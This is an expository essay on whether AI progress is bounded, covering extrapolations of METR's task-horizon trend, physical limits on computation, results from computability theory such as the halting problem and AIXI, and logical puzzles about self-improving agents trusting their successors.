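One of the models behind the scenario, from Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), extended METR's trend until the horizon was long enough for a "superhuman coder". Each doubling of the horizon took the same time in some runs and 10% less time than the one before in others. The forecasters gave the two versions roughly equal weight.

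The effect of that 10% is easy to calculate from the figures for November 2026. Start with a horizon of 27 hours and let the first doubling take 3.6 months. If each later doubling takes 10% less time, n doublings take

36 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, the total approaches 36 months, so the horizon passes every finite level before month 36. But a forecaster may care more about finite levels. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of software, extends METR's trend to levels such as a working month of 167 hours and a working year of 2,000 hours. The table adds a working life of 80,000 hours, or 40 working years.

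| Each doubling is shorter by | Working month | Working year | Working life | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | month 9.5 | month 22 | month 41.5 | never |
| 5% | month 9.1 | month 20 | month 32 | month 72 |
| 10% | month 8.7 | month 17 | month 25 | month 36 |
| 15% | month 8.3 | month 15 | month 20 | month 24 |

The assumption hardly changes the date at which the horizon reaches a working month, but it moves the date for a working life by as much as 21 months and determines whether there is a singular date at all. Soon after the horizon passes a working life, the numbers become meaningless, because METR defines the length of a task by how long a person takes to do it, and nobody could finish a task that long. In the 10% case, the horizon a month before the singular date is about 230 million working years.

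### The critique and the replies

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, makes this one of its main objections: when doublings keep getting shorter, the starting horizon has surprisingly little effect on the forecast. The example above has the same problem. If the horizon started at 27 seconds instead of 27 hours, with the same first doubling time, it would still become infinite at month 36. It would reach the length of a working life at about month 33, less than eight months later than before. If the doubling time were constant, the delay would be three and a half years. The forecast therefore depends very little on the measured horizon of today's AI, since making that horizon 3,600 times shorter barely changes the result.

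titotal also argued that the model had little evidence for its 10% figure and fitted past data poorly, and that a curve the team had publicised didn't come from the model. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected errors, but defended the idea that doublings could get shorter. An AI able to do tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI arrives at some date, exponential growth can't describe the whole path to it.

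That defence is sound, but it doesn't show when doublings should start to shorten, or by how much. The forecasters also suggested that longer tasks may need fewer new skills, so that an AI has less to learn in going from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. This is plausible, but the data so far show little sign of it. Nguyen and Fithian found that, above 30 minutes, each doubling of human time added roughly the same amount of difficulty for the AIs. Their data provide little evidence about tasks that take months.

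Early results went against the faster curve. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5, released that August, had a horizon of 25 minutes. METR had also found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, the kind of curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

Growth has sped up since then, but that doesn't settle the question. Six successive cuts of 10% would bring the old doubling time of 6.8 months down to 3.6, METR's latest figure, but so could a single change in how companies train AI. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, found that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again once reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success,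 used a large share of computing power. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold a year, so as of November growth had neither slowed as predicted nor clearly sped up further. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

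The AI Futures Project later replaced the original model with the AI Futures Model, which links the horizon to effective compute and directly represents AI's contribution to research. The new model at first gave later dates, but the *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026 sharply shortened the group's forecasts. Its authors all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down by a substantial amount. Before the update, the author with the earliest forecast gave even odds that such AI would arrive before 2029. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

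Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the new forecast could hold even if the 10% assumption is wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, similarly concludes from METR's assessment of Anthropic that progress is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. Naam disagrees, because the horizons that scenario implied are more than 100 times those OpenAI and Google observed in their own work. Both could be right about their own measures, since AI can speed up research a great deal by doing many short tasks. Replacing the best researchers and beating top experts are finite achievements, so neither requires an infinite horizon.

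### Scores that cannot become infinite

Other measures have a fixed maximum. On a test with 200 questions, the highest possible score is 100% and the next highest is 99.5%. If someone reports questions per mistake instead, correcting the one remaining mistake takes the score from 200 to infinity. The test also can't distinguish between two systems with full marks, even if one could answer far harder questions.

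The measure of intelligence that Hutter used in his discussion of AIXI has a maximum for a different reason. Shane Legg and Hutter set it out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). An agent's score is

Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V

The score is a sum over every environment that a computer program could generate. Each environment adds 2^(−K) × V, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it and V is the agent's expected success in it, from 0 to 1. There are infinitely many environments, but their weights, 2^(−K), add up to no more than 1, so no agent can score above 1.

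An agent close to this score's ceiling can still have much to gain in practice. If the shortest program for some environment is 1,000 bits long, going from complete failure to complete success there raises an agent's score by less than 10⁻³⁰⁰.

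## How much computation do physical laws allow?

Every AI system runs on a physical computer with limited energy, matter and time. Physicists have worked out how much computing these allow, whatever the technology. The table lists the four main limits.

| Limit | What it restricts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's principle | The energy lost as heat when a computer erases a bit | At least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature |
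| Margolus–Levitin theorem | Operations per second | At most 6 × 10³³ for each joule the computer contains |
| Bekenstein bound | Bits stored in a region | At most 3 × 10²⁶ for each joule of energy and metre of radius |
| Speed of light | How fast one part of a computer can affect another | 300,000 kilometres a second |

### The cost of erasing

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least k_BT ln 2 joules of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A computer that uses one watt at room temperature can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits a second.

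In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd explains why erasing a bit produces heat. In an isolated system, different microscopic states always lead to different later states. Resetting a bit to 0, whatever its earlier value, merges two states of the memory into one. The difference between them must then be preserved outside the memory, usually in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

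Cooling the computer helps only if there is somewhere cold to send the heat. On Earth, a refrigerator must pump that heat into warm air, which uses up the energy saved by cooling. In deep space, at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, a joule could erase about 110 times as many bits as on Earth.

Landauer's principle doesn't apply to steps that lose no information. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its output always reveals its input. An AND gate outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so it loses information. But in 1973 Charles Bennett proved that any computation can use reversible steps alone. One such step, the Toffoli gate, takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which stay unchanged.

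A computer could in principle run without producing any heat, but Lloyd expects every computer to produce some in practice, because computers make errors and correcting an error requires erasing information, which produces heat.

### Speed, memory and distance

Under the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a result in quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a fully distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. It can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. Splitting the energy equally among a million processors doesn't raise this maximum rate, because each can run at only a millionth of the speed. The computer has to contain this energy but doesn't have to use it up, so the theorem limits the rate of computation but not the total over endless time.

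Under the Bekenstein bound, a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light. According to *Emergent biological principles and the computational properties of the universe*, black holes reach this bound exactly.

The bound also limits software. A memory of n bits can hold at most 2ⁿ different programs. This number is enormous (about 10³⁰¹ for 1,000 bits) but finite, so on any test that gives every program a finite score, there is a highest score. An AI that only rewrites its own software on fixed hardware therefore can't improve without limit on such a test. The argument doesn't cover scores that can be infinite, such as the number of actions per mistake.

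Light takes about a 24th of a second to cross a distance equal to the Earth's diameter, so an Earth-sized computer could not react as a whole any faster. The speed of light also limits how quickly anyone can gather matter. Setting aside the expansion of space, a civilisation that spreads out for a time t can reach at most a sphere of radius ct, whose volume grows as t³. Every growing exponential eventually overtakes t³, so if each computer needs some minimum amount of matter, the number of computers can't keep growing exponentially, even in an infinite universe full of matter.

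### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd applied these limits to an imaginary laptop with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By E = mc², the laptop contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. He estimated its memory from the number of distinct states that radiation with this energy could have in a litre, which gave about 2 × 10³¹ bits. The Bekenstein bound is much looser and allows about 10⁴² bits.

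These figures assume that all the laptop's mass is available as energy for computing, and that someone can fully control every part of it. The memory would be at nearly 600 million degrees, and Lloyd compares it to a thermonuclear explosion. To avoid overheating while it corrected errors, the laptop would have to make fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Even then it would need a power supply of 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the output of the sun.

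The laptop would also act as many nearly separate computers, because each bit could flip billions of times before a signal moving at the speed of light crossed the laptop. Squeezing the kilogram into a black hole would remove that delay, but it would hold only about 4 × 10¹⁶ bits and would evaporate in roughly 10⁻¹⁹ seconds.

Lloyd also estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second if each atomic nucleus stored one bit and natural electromagnetic forces did the processing. This is ten orders of magnitude below the limit for the laptop, but reaching it doesn't require an explosion.

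### The universe so far

In *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), Lloyd applied the same reasoning to the observable universe and estimated that it can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations on about 10⁹⁰ bits since the Big Bang. If gravity can store information too, the number of bits rises to about 10¹²⁰. He estimated that all the computers people had ever built had performed no more than about 2 × 10³¹ operations in total.

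Seth Lloyd estimated how many operations the universe could have performed since the Big Bang. He took the mass of all the matter within the distance light could have travelled in that time, converted it to energy, applied the Margolus–Levitin limit and multiplied by the age of the universe. The calculation assumes the standard Big Bang model, with matter supplying most of the energy for most of the time, and ignores factors smaller than about ten. It also counts every movement of every particle as a possible operation, so the result is far more than any engineer could hope to achieve.

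This number is a total up to now, and it rises with time. *The Implications of a Cosmological Information Bound* gives a similar limit of 10¹²² bits, which grows as the square of the universe's age because light from more matter has time to arrive. By this formula, a universe ten times as old could hold a hundred times as many bits. If this growth never stopped, the limit would be potentially infinite. Showing that the total has a permanent ceiling requires an argument about the distant future.

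### Dyson's endless thought

The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in 1979 that a civilisation could think forever on a finite supply of energy. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (1999), describe his scheme in detail before criticising it.

Dyson assumed that thought depends on a system's structure, not its material, and that a colder copy of a thinking system would have the same thoughts more slowly. At half the temperature, each thought takes twice as long and uses half as much energy. As the universe expands and cools, a civilisation can cool with it and use steadily less energy per thought. Infinitely many thoughts could then require only a finite total amount of energy.

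The difficulty is getting rid of waste heat. As the temperature T falls, the heat the civilisation produces falls as T², but the heat that a fixed amount of matter can radiate falls as T³, so below a certain temperature the civilisation can't cool itself fast enough. Dyson proposed that it hibernate for longer and longer periods and continue to radiate heat while it slept.

Suppose the temperature falls as t^(−p), and the fraction of time spent awake falls in proportion to the temperature. The two totals are then

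- thought: proportional to ∫ t^(−2p) dt, which is infinite if p is at most 1/2;
- energy: proportional to ∫ t^(−3p) dt, which is finite if p is above 1/3.

Any p above 1/3 and up to 1/2 therefore gives unlimited thought for limited energy. Dyson used 3/8. At that value, if the civilisation starts now, it uses half its energy by the time the universe is 256 times its present age, and half of what remains by 65,536 times. Each stage uses half as much energy as the one before but contains four times as much thought. Dyson calculated that a society as complex as humanity would need about as much energy in total as the sun gives off in eight hours.

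This would be a potential infinity of thought, but very different from an intelligence explosion, because the civilisation would think less each year. Its total thinking time would grow as the fourth root of the universe's age, so a tenfold increase would require the universe to become ten thousand times older.

### Why accelerating expansion sets a cap

Astronomers reported in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, a fixed amount of energy in each unit volume of empty space. With a cosmological constant, Dyson's scheme fails for two reasons. Everything beyond a certain distance, which Krauss and Starkman put at about 18 billion light years, is permanently out of reach. Space also keeps a faint background of radiation whose temperature never falls below about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. A civilisation would have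 to use energy on refrigeration to stay colder than that, so the energy it needs for each thought would stop falling and its supply would run out.

Krauss and Starkman's *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004) calculates how much information a civilisation could ever process. It considers self-replicating machines that spread out at nearly the speed of light, turn all the matter they find into radiation and beam it home. Only an eighth of the volume inside the horizon is close enough for this to work. The expansion of space also stretches the radiation on its way back, so on average only an eighth of the energy arrives. The civilisation therefore collects 1/64 of the energy of the matter within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. At the lowest possible temperature, processing a bit takes at least 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules. Dividing the energy collected by the energy per bit gives a limit of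 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits for the entire future.

If the machines computed where they were and sent home only the results, the total would be about a sixth as large, because each machine would eventually lose contact with home. The limit also means computing power can't keep doubling every 18 months for more than about 600 years, since 399 doublings from a single bit are enough to reach it.

The calculation assumes that processing each bit uses energy, which a perfectly reversible computer might avoid. Krauss and Starkman had already considered this possibility in 1999. A civilisation with finite resources has a finite memory, and once the memory is full, it has to erase something before it can store anything new. If it never erases anything, it eventually repeats itself. A reversible computer with two bits has four possible states, so it returns to its starting state after at most four steps. With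 n bits, it returns after at most 2ⁿ steps. Such a machine could run forever, but it would produce only finitely many different results.

Dyson saw that a finite memory would be a problem. He proposed storing information in quantities such as the angle between two stars, which a civilisation could measure more and more precisely as the universe expanded. The capacity of this memory would grow with the logarithm of time. In an accelerating universe, however, stars that gravity doesn't hold together eventually disappear from each other's view, so that example no longer works.

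Krauss and Starkman also raise objections that don't depend on a cosmological constant. Hibernation needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will one day break, with nobody awake to repair it. They also argue that no civilisation could collect more than a finite amount of energy in any expanding universe, even one that contains an infinite amount. They conclude that endless thought is implausible under any cosmology, though they allow that exotic effects of gravity, such as the creation of new universes, might make it possible. These general arguments are less secure than their calculation for an accelerating universe, because they have to cover every strategy anyone might invent.

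But the calculation also assumes that the energy of empty space stays constant. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) contrasts a universe with a cosmological constant, which can never cool to almost absolute zero, with one that expands forever without it. If the energy of empty space faded to nothing, the lowest temperature would also fall towards zero, and Dyson's scheme would face only the general objections. If that energy grew stronger, Krauss and Starkman find that the limit would be much lower. In the simplest model of an accelerating universe, then, even a potential infinity of computation is impossible, however much time there is.

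### Could physics allow an actual infinity?

In Tipler's Omega Point theory, the universe collapses and its radiation becomes hotter. This leaves more energy for computing, and Tipler argued that infinitely many operations could take place before the end.

A calculation in Lloyd's 2002 paper counts against the idea that a collapsing universe could perform infinite computation. If the universe collapses evenly, the available energy rises as 1/√t, where t is the time left. If the rate of computing rises in the same way, the total over the final second is only twice what it would be if the rate stayed where it was at the start of that second. For the total to be infinite, the energy would have to rise at least as fast as 1/t. The calculation leaves out the additional energy that Tipler expected an uneven collapse to supply. But Lloyd also thinks quantum gravity would probably prevent an infinite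 total by limiting how much energy fits into a given space. The expansion of our universe is also accelerating, with no sign of a collapse.

Since Tipler's universe has no time after its end, even this infinity would be only potential. An actual infinity would need someone to be there when the whole infinite computation was over. Some solutions of Einstein's equations, called Malament–Hogarth spacetimes after David Malament and Mark Hogarth, allow this. One of them describes an idealised rotating black hole. In such a spacetime, a computer can run forever by its own clock, while a traveller takes only a finite time to reach a point where the computer's entire history is in the past. The computer could check every whole number for some property and send a signal if it found an example. If no signal had arrived by that point, the traveller would know that no whole number had the property, which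 in some cases no ordinary computer could establish.

Physicists have several objections to this scheme. Light that falls towards the traveller gains energy without limit, so even a faint signal could be deadly. The region of the black hole it depends on is probably unstable, and a slight disturbance would destroy it. The computer would also need an endless supply of energy and memory, and would have to run forever without breaking down. If Krauss and Starkman are right about our universe, the computer would run out of both energy and memory, and the traveller would see only a finite computation.

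### How far away are the limits?

These bounds are remote, and how remote they are matters more to a forecaster than their existence. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (March 2025), from the research organisation Forethought, roughly estimates the distance in effective compute. Gains in software, chip design and the number of chips multiply, so their orders of magnitude can be added.

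The estimate for software starts with the human brain, which performs about 10²⁴ calculations while learning over a lifetime. Forethought expected that training GPT-6 would take about 10²⁹. If each of those calculations was as useful as one in the brain, AI training would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. But the brain is also far from ideal, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, much of their learning material is poor, and evolution had to work within biological limits. Forethought allows another four to ten orders of magnitude for these shortcomings, for a total of nine to fifteen, with a midpoint of twelve.

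For chips, the estimate uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. A calculation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and gives back 8, so it loses at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to cover the intermediate steps. At room temperature, a joule could then power 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations. Chips in 2025 performed about 10¹³ per joule, so efficiency could improve by a little over six factors of ten. The present kind of chip could achieve only about two of these. Reversible computing could go beyond all six.

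The third source is more chips. AI used between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought supposes that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available to AI by more than 100,000. Capturing all the sun's light would multiply it by another billion.

| What improves | Factors of ten | Doublings |
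|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 40 |
| Software and chip design | 18 | 60 |
| Both, with more chips powered from Earth | 23 | 76 |
| Both, with chips using all the sun's energy | 32 | 106 |

In a related estimate from the same month, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill put the gain from software at about 13 factors of ten, or 43 doublings. If effective compute doubled once a year, it would reach that ceiling in the late 2060s. If the first doubling took six months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before, it would reach the ceiling in just under five years, about three weeks before the date when it would become infinite if there were no ceiling.

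The software figure is the weakest of the three, although it matters most for a rapid explosion because new software doesn't require building factories. It rests on a comparison with the brain and a guess about how much better than a brain a learner could be, not on a law of physics. Nine and fifteen factors of ten differ by a factor of a million. The chip figure comes from a physical law, but that law has a known exception.

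### Which ceiling comes first?

Improvement may stop well short of the physical limits. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists six kinds of ceiling:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner couldn't predict some chaotic systems, or some situations that depend on what other agents decide.
- **Intelligence for given resources.** The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and reaching the others would take a very long time.
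- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may be far below the best possible program.
- **Training data.** There may be too little information about some subjects, especially knowledge that people can't easily put into words.
- **The starting system.** Some flaw in the first AI may stop the climb before any of the other limits matters.

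Improvement stops at the lowest of these ceilings, and the laws of physics set only some of them. Lloyd's figure of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second can't be used to predict when AI developers will run out of useful training data. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, two intelligence explosions might also end at quite different levels if the first AI in one had a flaw that the first AI in the other lacked.

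A single level that AI can't pass, however high, is enough to refute the claim that AI will pass every level. Krauss and Starkman's limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits implies that there is such a level, if AI can't pass every level with a finite amount of computing. But refuting the claim that AI will pass a particular level requires a limit below that level, and all the physical limits are far above human intelligence. Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter, for example, could perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Even if each of the brain's calculations took 10,000 of these operations, the kilogram could do a human lifetime's worth of learning a trillion times in one second.

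## What do computability and complexity theory rule out?

A computer could not do some tasks even if physics set no limits. Hartmanis and Stearns, in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, begin from Alan Turing's proof that machines can compute some sequences of numbers but not others. Many tasks that a machine can do still take far too long. Cook (1982) recounts that researchers turned to these slow tasks once they understood which problems computers can solve at all. More computing power helps with a slow task, but no finite amount of it is enough to solve an uncomputable one.

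### The halting problem

Some programs stop and others run forever. The halting problem is to write a program H that takes any program p and input x and always correctly determines whether p would stop when run on x.

Suppose someone had written H. They could then write another program, D, which takes the text of a program p, uses H to check whether p would stop when run on its own text, and does the opposite. When D is run on its own text, it runs for ever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

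This proof covers every AI that is a program, including any that a later AI might build. But it rules out only a method that works in every case. If a program never gives a wrong answer about halting, it must leave some case unanswered, and a second program could include the answer to that case. The second program would also leave cases unanswered, and a third could answer some of those. Improvement can therefore continue forever without producing a program that answers every case.

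The proof also assumes unlimited memory. Real machines have finite memory, so their halting problem is solvable in principle, but solving it can take an infeasible amount of computation. A computer with n bits of memory and no outside input either stops or starts to repeat itself within 2ⁿ steps, so a larger computer could determine whether it halts by simulating it and counting the steps. With only 1,000 bits, the count could far exceed 10¹²⁰, Lloyd's limit on the number of operations the universe could have performed so far.

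### Approaching an answer without knowing how close it is

One method of guessing whether a program halts always ends up right. The guesser says "runs forever" while the program is running and switches to "halts" if it stops. The guess changes at most once, but if the program does run forever, the guesser can never be sure that the guess is final.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) calls a quantity "limit computable" if some program produces a series of estimates that converge on it. Anyone can stop the program at any time and take its latest estimate, which will be close to the true value if the program has run for long enough. In general, though, nobody knows how long that is.

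For example, put all programs in a numbered list, and let x be the sum of 1/2 if the first program eventually stops, 1/4 if the second does, 1/8 if the third does, and so on. Running more of the programs for longer gives totals that rise towards x. We can't always tell how far a total is from x, as we can with the full series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, because the first program might stop after a trillion steps and add 1/2. If we could tell when the total was less than 1/1024 short of x, we would also know which of the first ten programs never stop.

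### AIXI and its finite version

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, considers every environment that a program could generate. It gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, discards those that conflict with its observations, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, because there are infinitely many environments to consider and some of their programs never produce their next output. The halting problem means that no algorithm can identify all of those programs.

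In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter wrote that a program could still produce outputs that converge on AIXI's choice, although "we can never be sure" that they have reached it. Leike and Hutter later proved that this was too optimistic. Two actions may have the same expected reward, and no finite calculation can establish an exact tie, since the values might differ at the next decimal place. The original formula for an endless future also included only futures in which the agent survives for ever. Leike and Hutter solved the first problem by accepting any action within a small margin of the best, and the second by changing the formula. Their revised agent is limit computable, which means that a program's outputs can converge on its choice.

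They argue that any ideal of a perfect agent must meet this standard to guide practical research. The standard is low, because a series of AI systems could approach the revised agent for ever without anyone being able to work out how much further they had to go.

The society of AIXIs that Hutter imagined has a further problem, because AIXI plans for environments that a program can generate, and no program can generate an environment containing another AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which develops the theory for several agents learning together, raises this case when discussing AIXI's assumption that the true environment is among those it considers.

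Hutter also designed a finite version, AIXItl. The designer chooses a maximum program length l and a maximum time t per decision. AIXItl runs programs within these limits. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will bring, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. To keep inflated estimates from winning, AIXItl uses only programs that have a proof, no longer than a chosen length, that they never overestimate the reward.

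By this measure, AIXItl does at least as well as any program that meets the same conditions. The computation time for each decision is proportional to 2^l × t. There are more than 10¹²⁰ programs of up to 400 bits, the length of 50 characters of ordinary text. Running each of them for a single step would exceed Lloyd's limit on the number of operations for the universe.

### Infinite computers and impossibly large ones

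Neither AIXI nor AIXItl can be built, but for different reasons. *Hypercomputer*, an entry that Yudkowsky edited for the AI alignment reference site Arbital, defines a hypercomputer as an imaginary device that answers questions no finite computer could, however large. AIXI would need such a device. To determine whether a program runs forever by running it, a hypercomputer would have to complete an endless computation, which is an actual infinity.

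Arbital's *Unphysically large finite computer* describes the kind of computer AIXItl needs. Our universe might supply 10¹⁰⁰ computations to someone clever enough, but not 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰. An engineer can treat this computer and the infinite one AIXI needs as equally unavailable. For a theorist, the finite one is sometimes better because infinite cases can create mathematical problems. For example, AIXI has trouble with exact ties, but AIXItl compares finite estimates, so it can always tell whether two of them are equal.

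Alignment Forum's *unbounded analysis* uses the history of chess to explain why people study machines that nobody can build. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no arrangement of wheels and gears could play chess, because the machine could not know the opponent's replies in advance. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every possible line of play. The search is finite, since a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, but it is far too long to carry out. Shannon had still shown what kind of work a chess computer has to do. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat the world champion, and Deep Blue still didn't play perfectly. Describing a program that can't be run in practice can correct a mistake like Poe's, but it gives very little idea of when a practical one will arrive.

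### Problems with no fastest program

Some problems have no fastest program, just as there is no largest whole number. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that, for any speed-up a computer can calculate, there is a problem for which any program can be replaced by one that is faster by at least that much on all but finitely many inputs. *Blum Complexity Measures* (2004) gives a version in which a program that takes t steps can always be replaced by one that takes log t.

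Sheffield (2023), in *asymptotes in asymptotics*, proves a milder version, in which the number of steps falls to its square root. The proof invents a problem with one yes-or-no answer for each input length n:

1. List all programs in alphabetical order, and give the i-th program an allowance of 2^(2^(n−i)) steps at length n.
2. At each length, run the first n programs within their allowances. Take the first one that finishes and has not been caught at a shorter length.
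3. Define the correct answer at that length as the opposite of what this program answers. The program is now caught, because it has given a wrong answer.

Any program that keeps finishing within its time allowance is eventually ruled out as a solution. A program that solves the problem must therefore be slow, and those that come early in alphabetical order must be slowest.

But each program has to be caught only once, so someone who knew whether and where each of the first k programs gets caught could record this in a short table and skip the slowest runs. The resulting program takes roughly 2^(2^(n−k)) steps. At length n = 10, that is about 10³⁰⁸ steps with no table, 10¹⁵⁴ with k = 1 and 10⁷⁷ with k = 2. Since k can be any whole number, there is always a faster program.

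This is a poor guide to practice, though it looks like the endless self-improvement some writers expect of AI. The number of steps a program takes on any one input is a whole number, so it can't keep falling forever. On any fixed set of inputs, therefore, the improvements run out, and later programs are faster only on longer and longer inputs. Van Emde Boas (1975) remarks in *Ten Years of Speedup* that a program that becomes faster only beyond 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is worthless for practical computing.

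Blum proved that no procedure can turn every program for such a problem into a faster correct one. Van Emde Boas shows that little information is missing. To skip the first u programs, it's enough to know how many of them will ever be caught. That number is between 0 and u, so one of just u + 1 candidate programs must be right, but no general method identifies it.

A system that accepts only programs it can prove correct cannot find an endless series of large speedups. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes an algorithm that searches through all possible proofs while running the fastest program it has found so far. On large inputs, it takes at most about five times as long as any program whose correctness and time bound can be proved, provided the time bound is quick to calculate. Later provable discoveries therefore couldn't improve on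 it by much more than a factor of five. However, the algorithm also has a delay that doesn't depend on the input but grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so finding a proof of even a few hundred bits could be physically impossible.

Blum's problem is also artificial. For matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the computing time in modern AI, Sheffield points out that a best algorithm does exist if one allows random choices and ignores constant factors. This algorithm tries every program in turn, for longer and longer, and checks each output. It works because a computer can check a proposed product much faster than any known method can calculate one.

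### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an AI acts only when it has proved, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. It can't approve the successor's future actions one by one, because predicting them all exactly would require simulating the successor, and according to the Alignment Forum entry, an agent would have to be larger than the agent it simulates. So it needs a general argument that the successor's actions will be safe because the successor will act only when T proves an action safe, and whatever T proves safe is safe.

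The middle step fails because of a theorem the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. If T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T already proves P. A system that proved this conditional for every statement P would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. LessWrong's *tiling agents* uses "tiling" for agents that build similar or better versions of themselves, and calls the failure of trust between an agent and those versions the Löbian obstacle.

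One proposed repair uses a descending sequence of systems. Let T₁ be T₀ with the added assumption that T₀'s proofs are reliable, let T₂ be T₁ with the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An AI that reasons in T₅₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₄₉, and the chain can continue for 50 generations, which would be enough for the 49 in the earlier example based on Chalmers's argument. But each AI has to reason in a weaker system than its maker, and the chain has to end at T₀.

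Another repair is to drop the demand for proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties from one generation to the next, but Demski and colleagues sketch the first basic results of that kind, for agents that maximise expected utility.

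Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the obstacle, since Andrew Critch has proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with bounded proofs. The obstacle stands in the way of a safety guarantee covering every later generation, but it doesn't prevent the self-improvement now under way, because AI companies already approve new models by testing them, without proving much about them.

### The procrastination paradox

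If an AI could trust its successors completely, it would face a different problem. Suppose its task is to press a button at least once, at any time. It may leave the task to a successor if it can prove that someone will press the button. The successor follows the same rule, so it will either press the button or have a proof that a later agent will. The first AI trusts such proofs, concludes that someone will press the button, and does nothing. Every later agent reasons the same way, so no one ever presses the button.

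Let Pₙ mean "agent n or a later agent presses the button". Each agent relies on the fact that Pₙ₊₁ implies Pₙ. This holds for every n, even if every Pₙ is false. In a chain of 100 agents, the last has no successor and must press the button itself, so P₁₀₀ is true, and therefore so are P₉₉, P₉₈ and all the others. An endless chain has no last agent to start from. The agents treat it as a completed chain that contains a press somewhere, but at every stage it contains only another promise. Chalmers's induction doesn't have this fault, because it starts from a first machine and works forwards.

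Yampolskiy (2015) applies the paradox to self-improvement in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. An AI that considers a change to its code equally desirable now and later may put it off forever, even after proving that the change would help.

A deadline solves the problem by making the chain finite. If the task is to press the button by step 100, the agent at step 100 can't leave it to a successor. The countdown of formal systems has the same effect, because an agent that reasons in T₀ can't approve a successor and has to act. For an agent that maximises expected reward, a small penalty for delay is enough. If pressing the button is worth 1 now and at most 0.99 after any delay, the agent presses it now. Real AI systems nearly always face some penalty of this kind, such as competition or electricity bills, so procrastination seems unlikely to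 stop them in practice.

### Can a program create something better than itself?

Yampolskiy collects many other possible limits on self-improving software, the most general of which is the argument from algorithmic information. The algorithmic information in a program is the length of the shortest program that could generate it. Suppose a program with no outside input writes a second program, which writes a third, and so on. The first program, plus a short instruction to run it and take the millionth result, fully describes the millionth program. The number in that instruction takes about 20 bits for the millionth program and about 30 for the billionth. Yampolskiy cites a proof by Matt Mahoney that the information in the nth version grows no faster than the logarithm of n, and infers that such a system could gain very little knowledge.

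The proof is sound for a system that receives no outside data, but AI systems learn from text, experiments and users. Each bit of that data can add as much as one bit of algorithmic information, so a terabyte could add 8 trillion bits.

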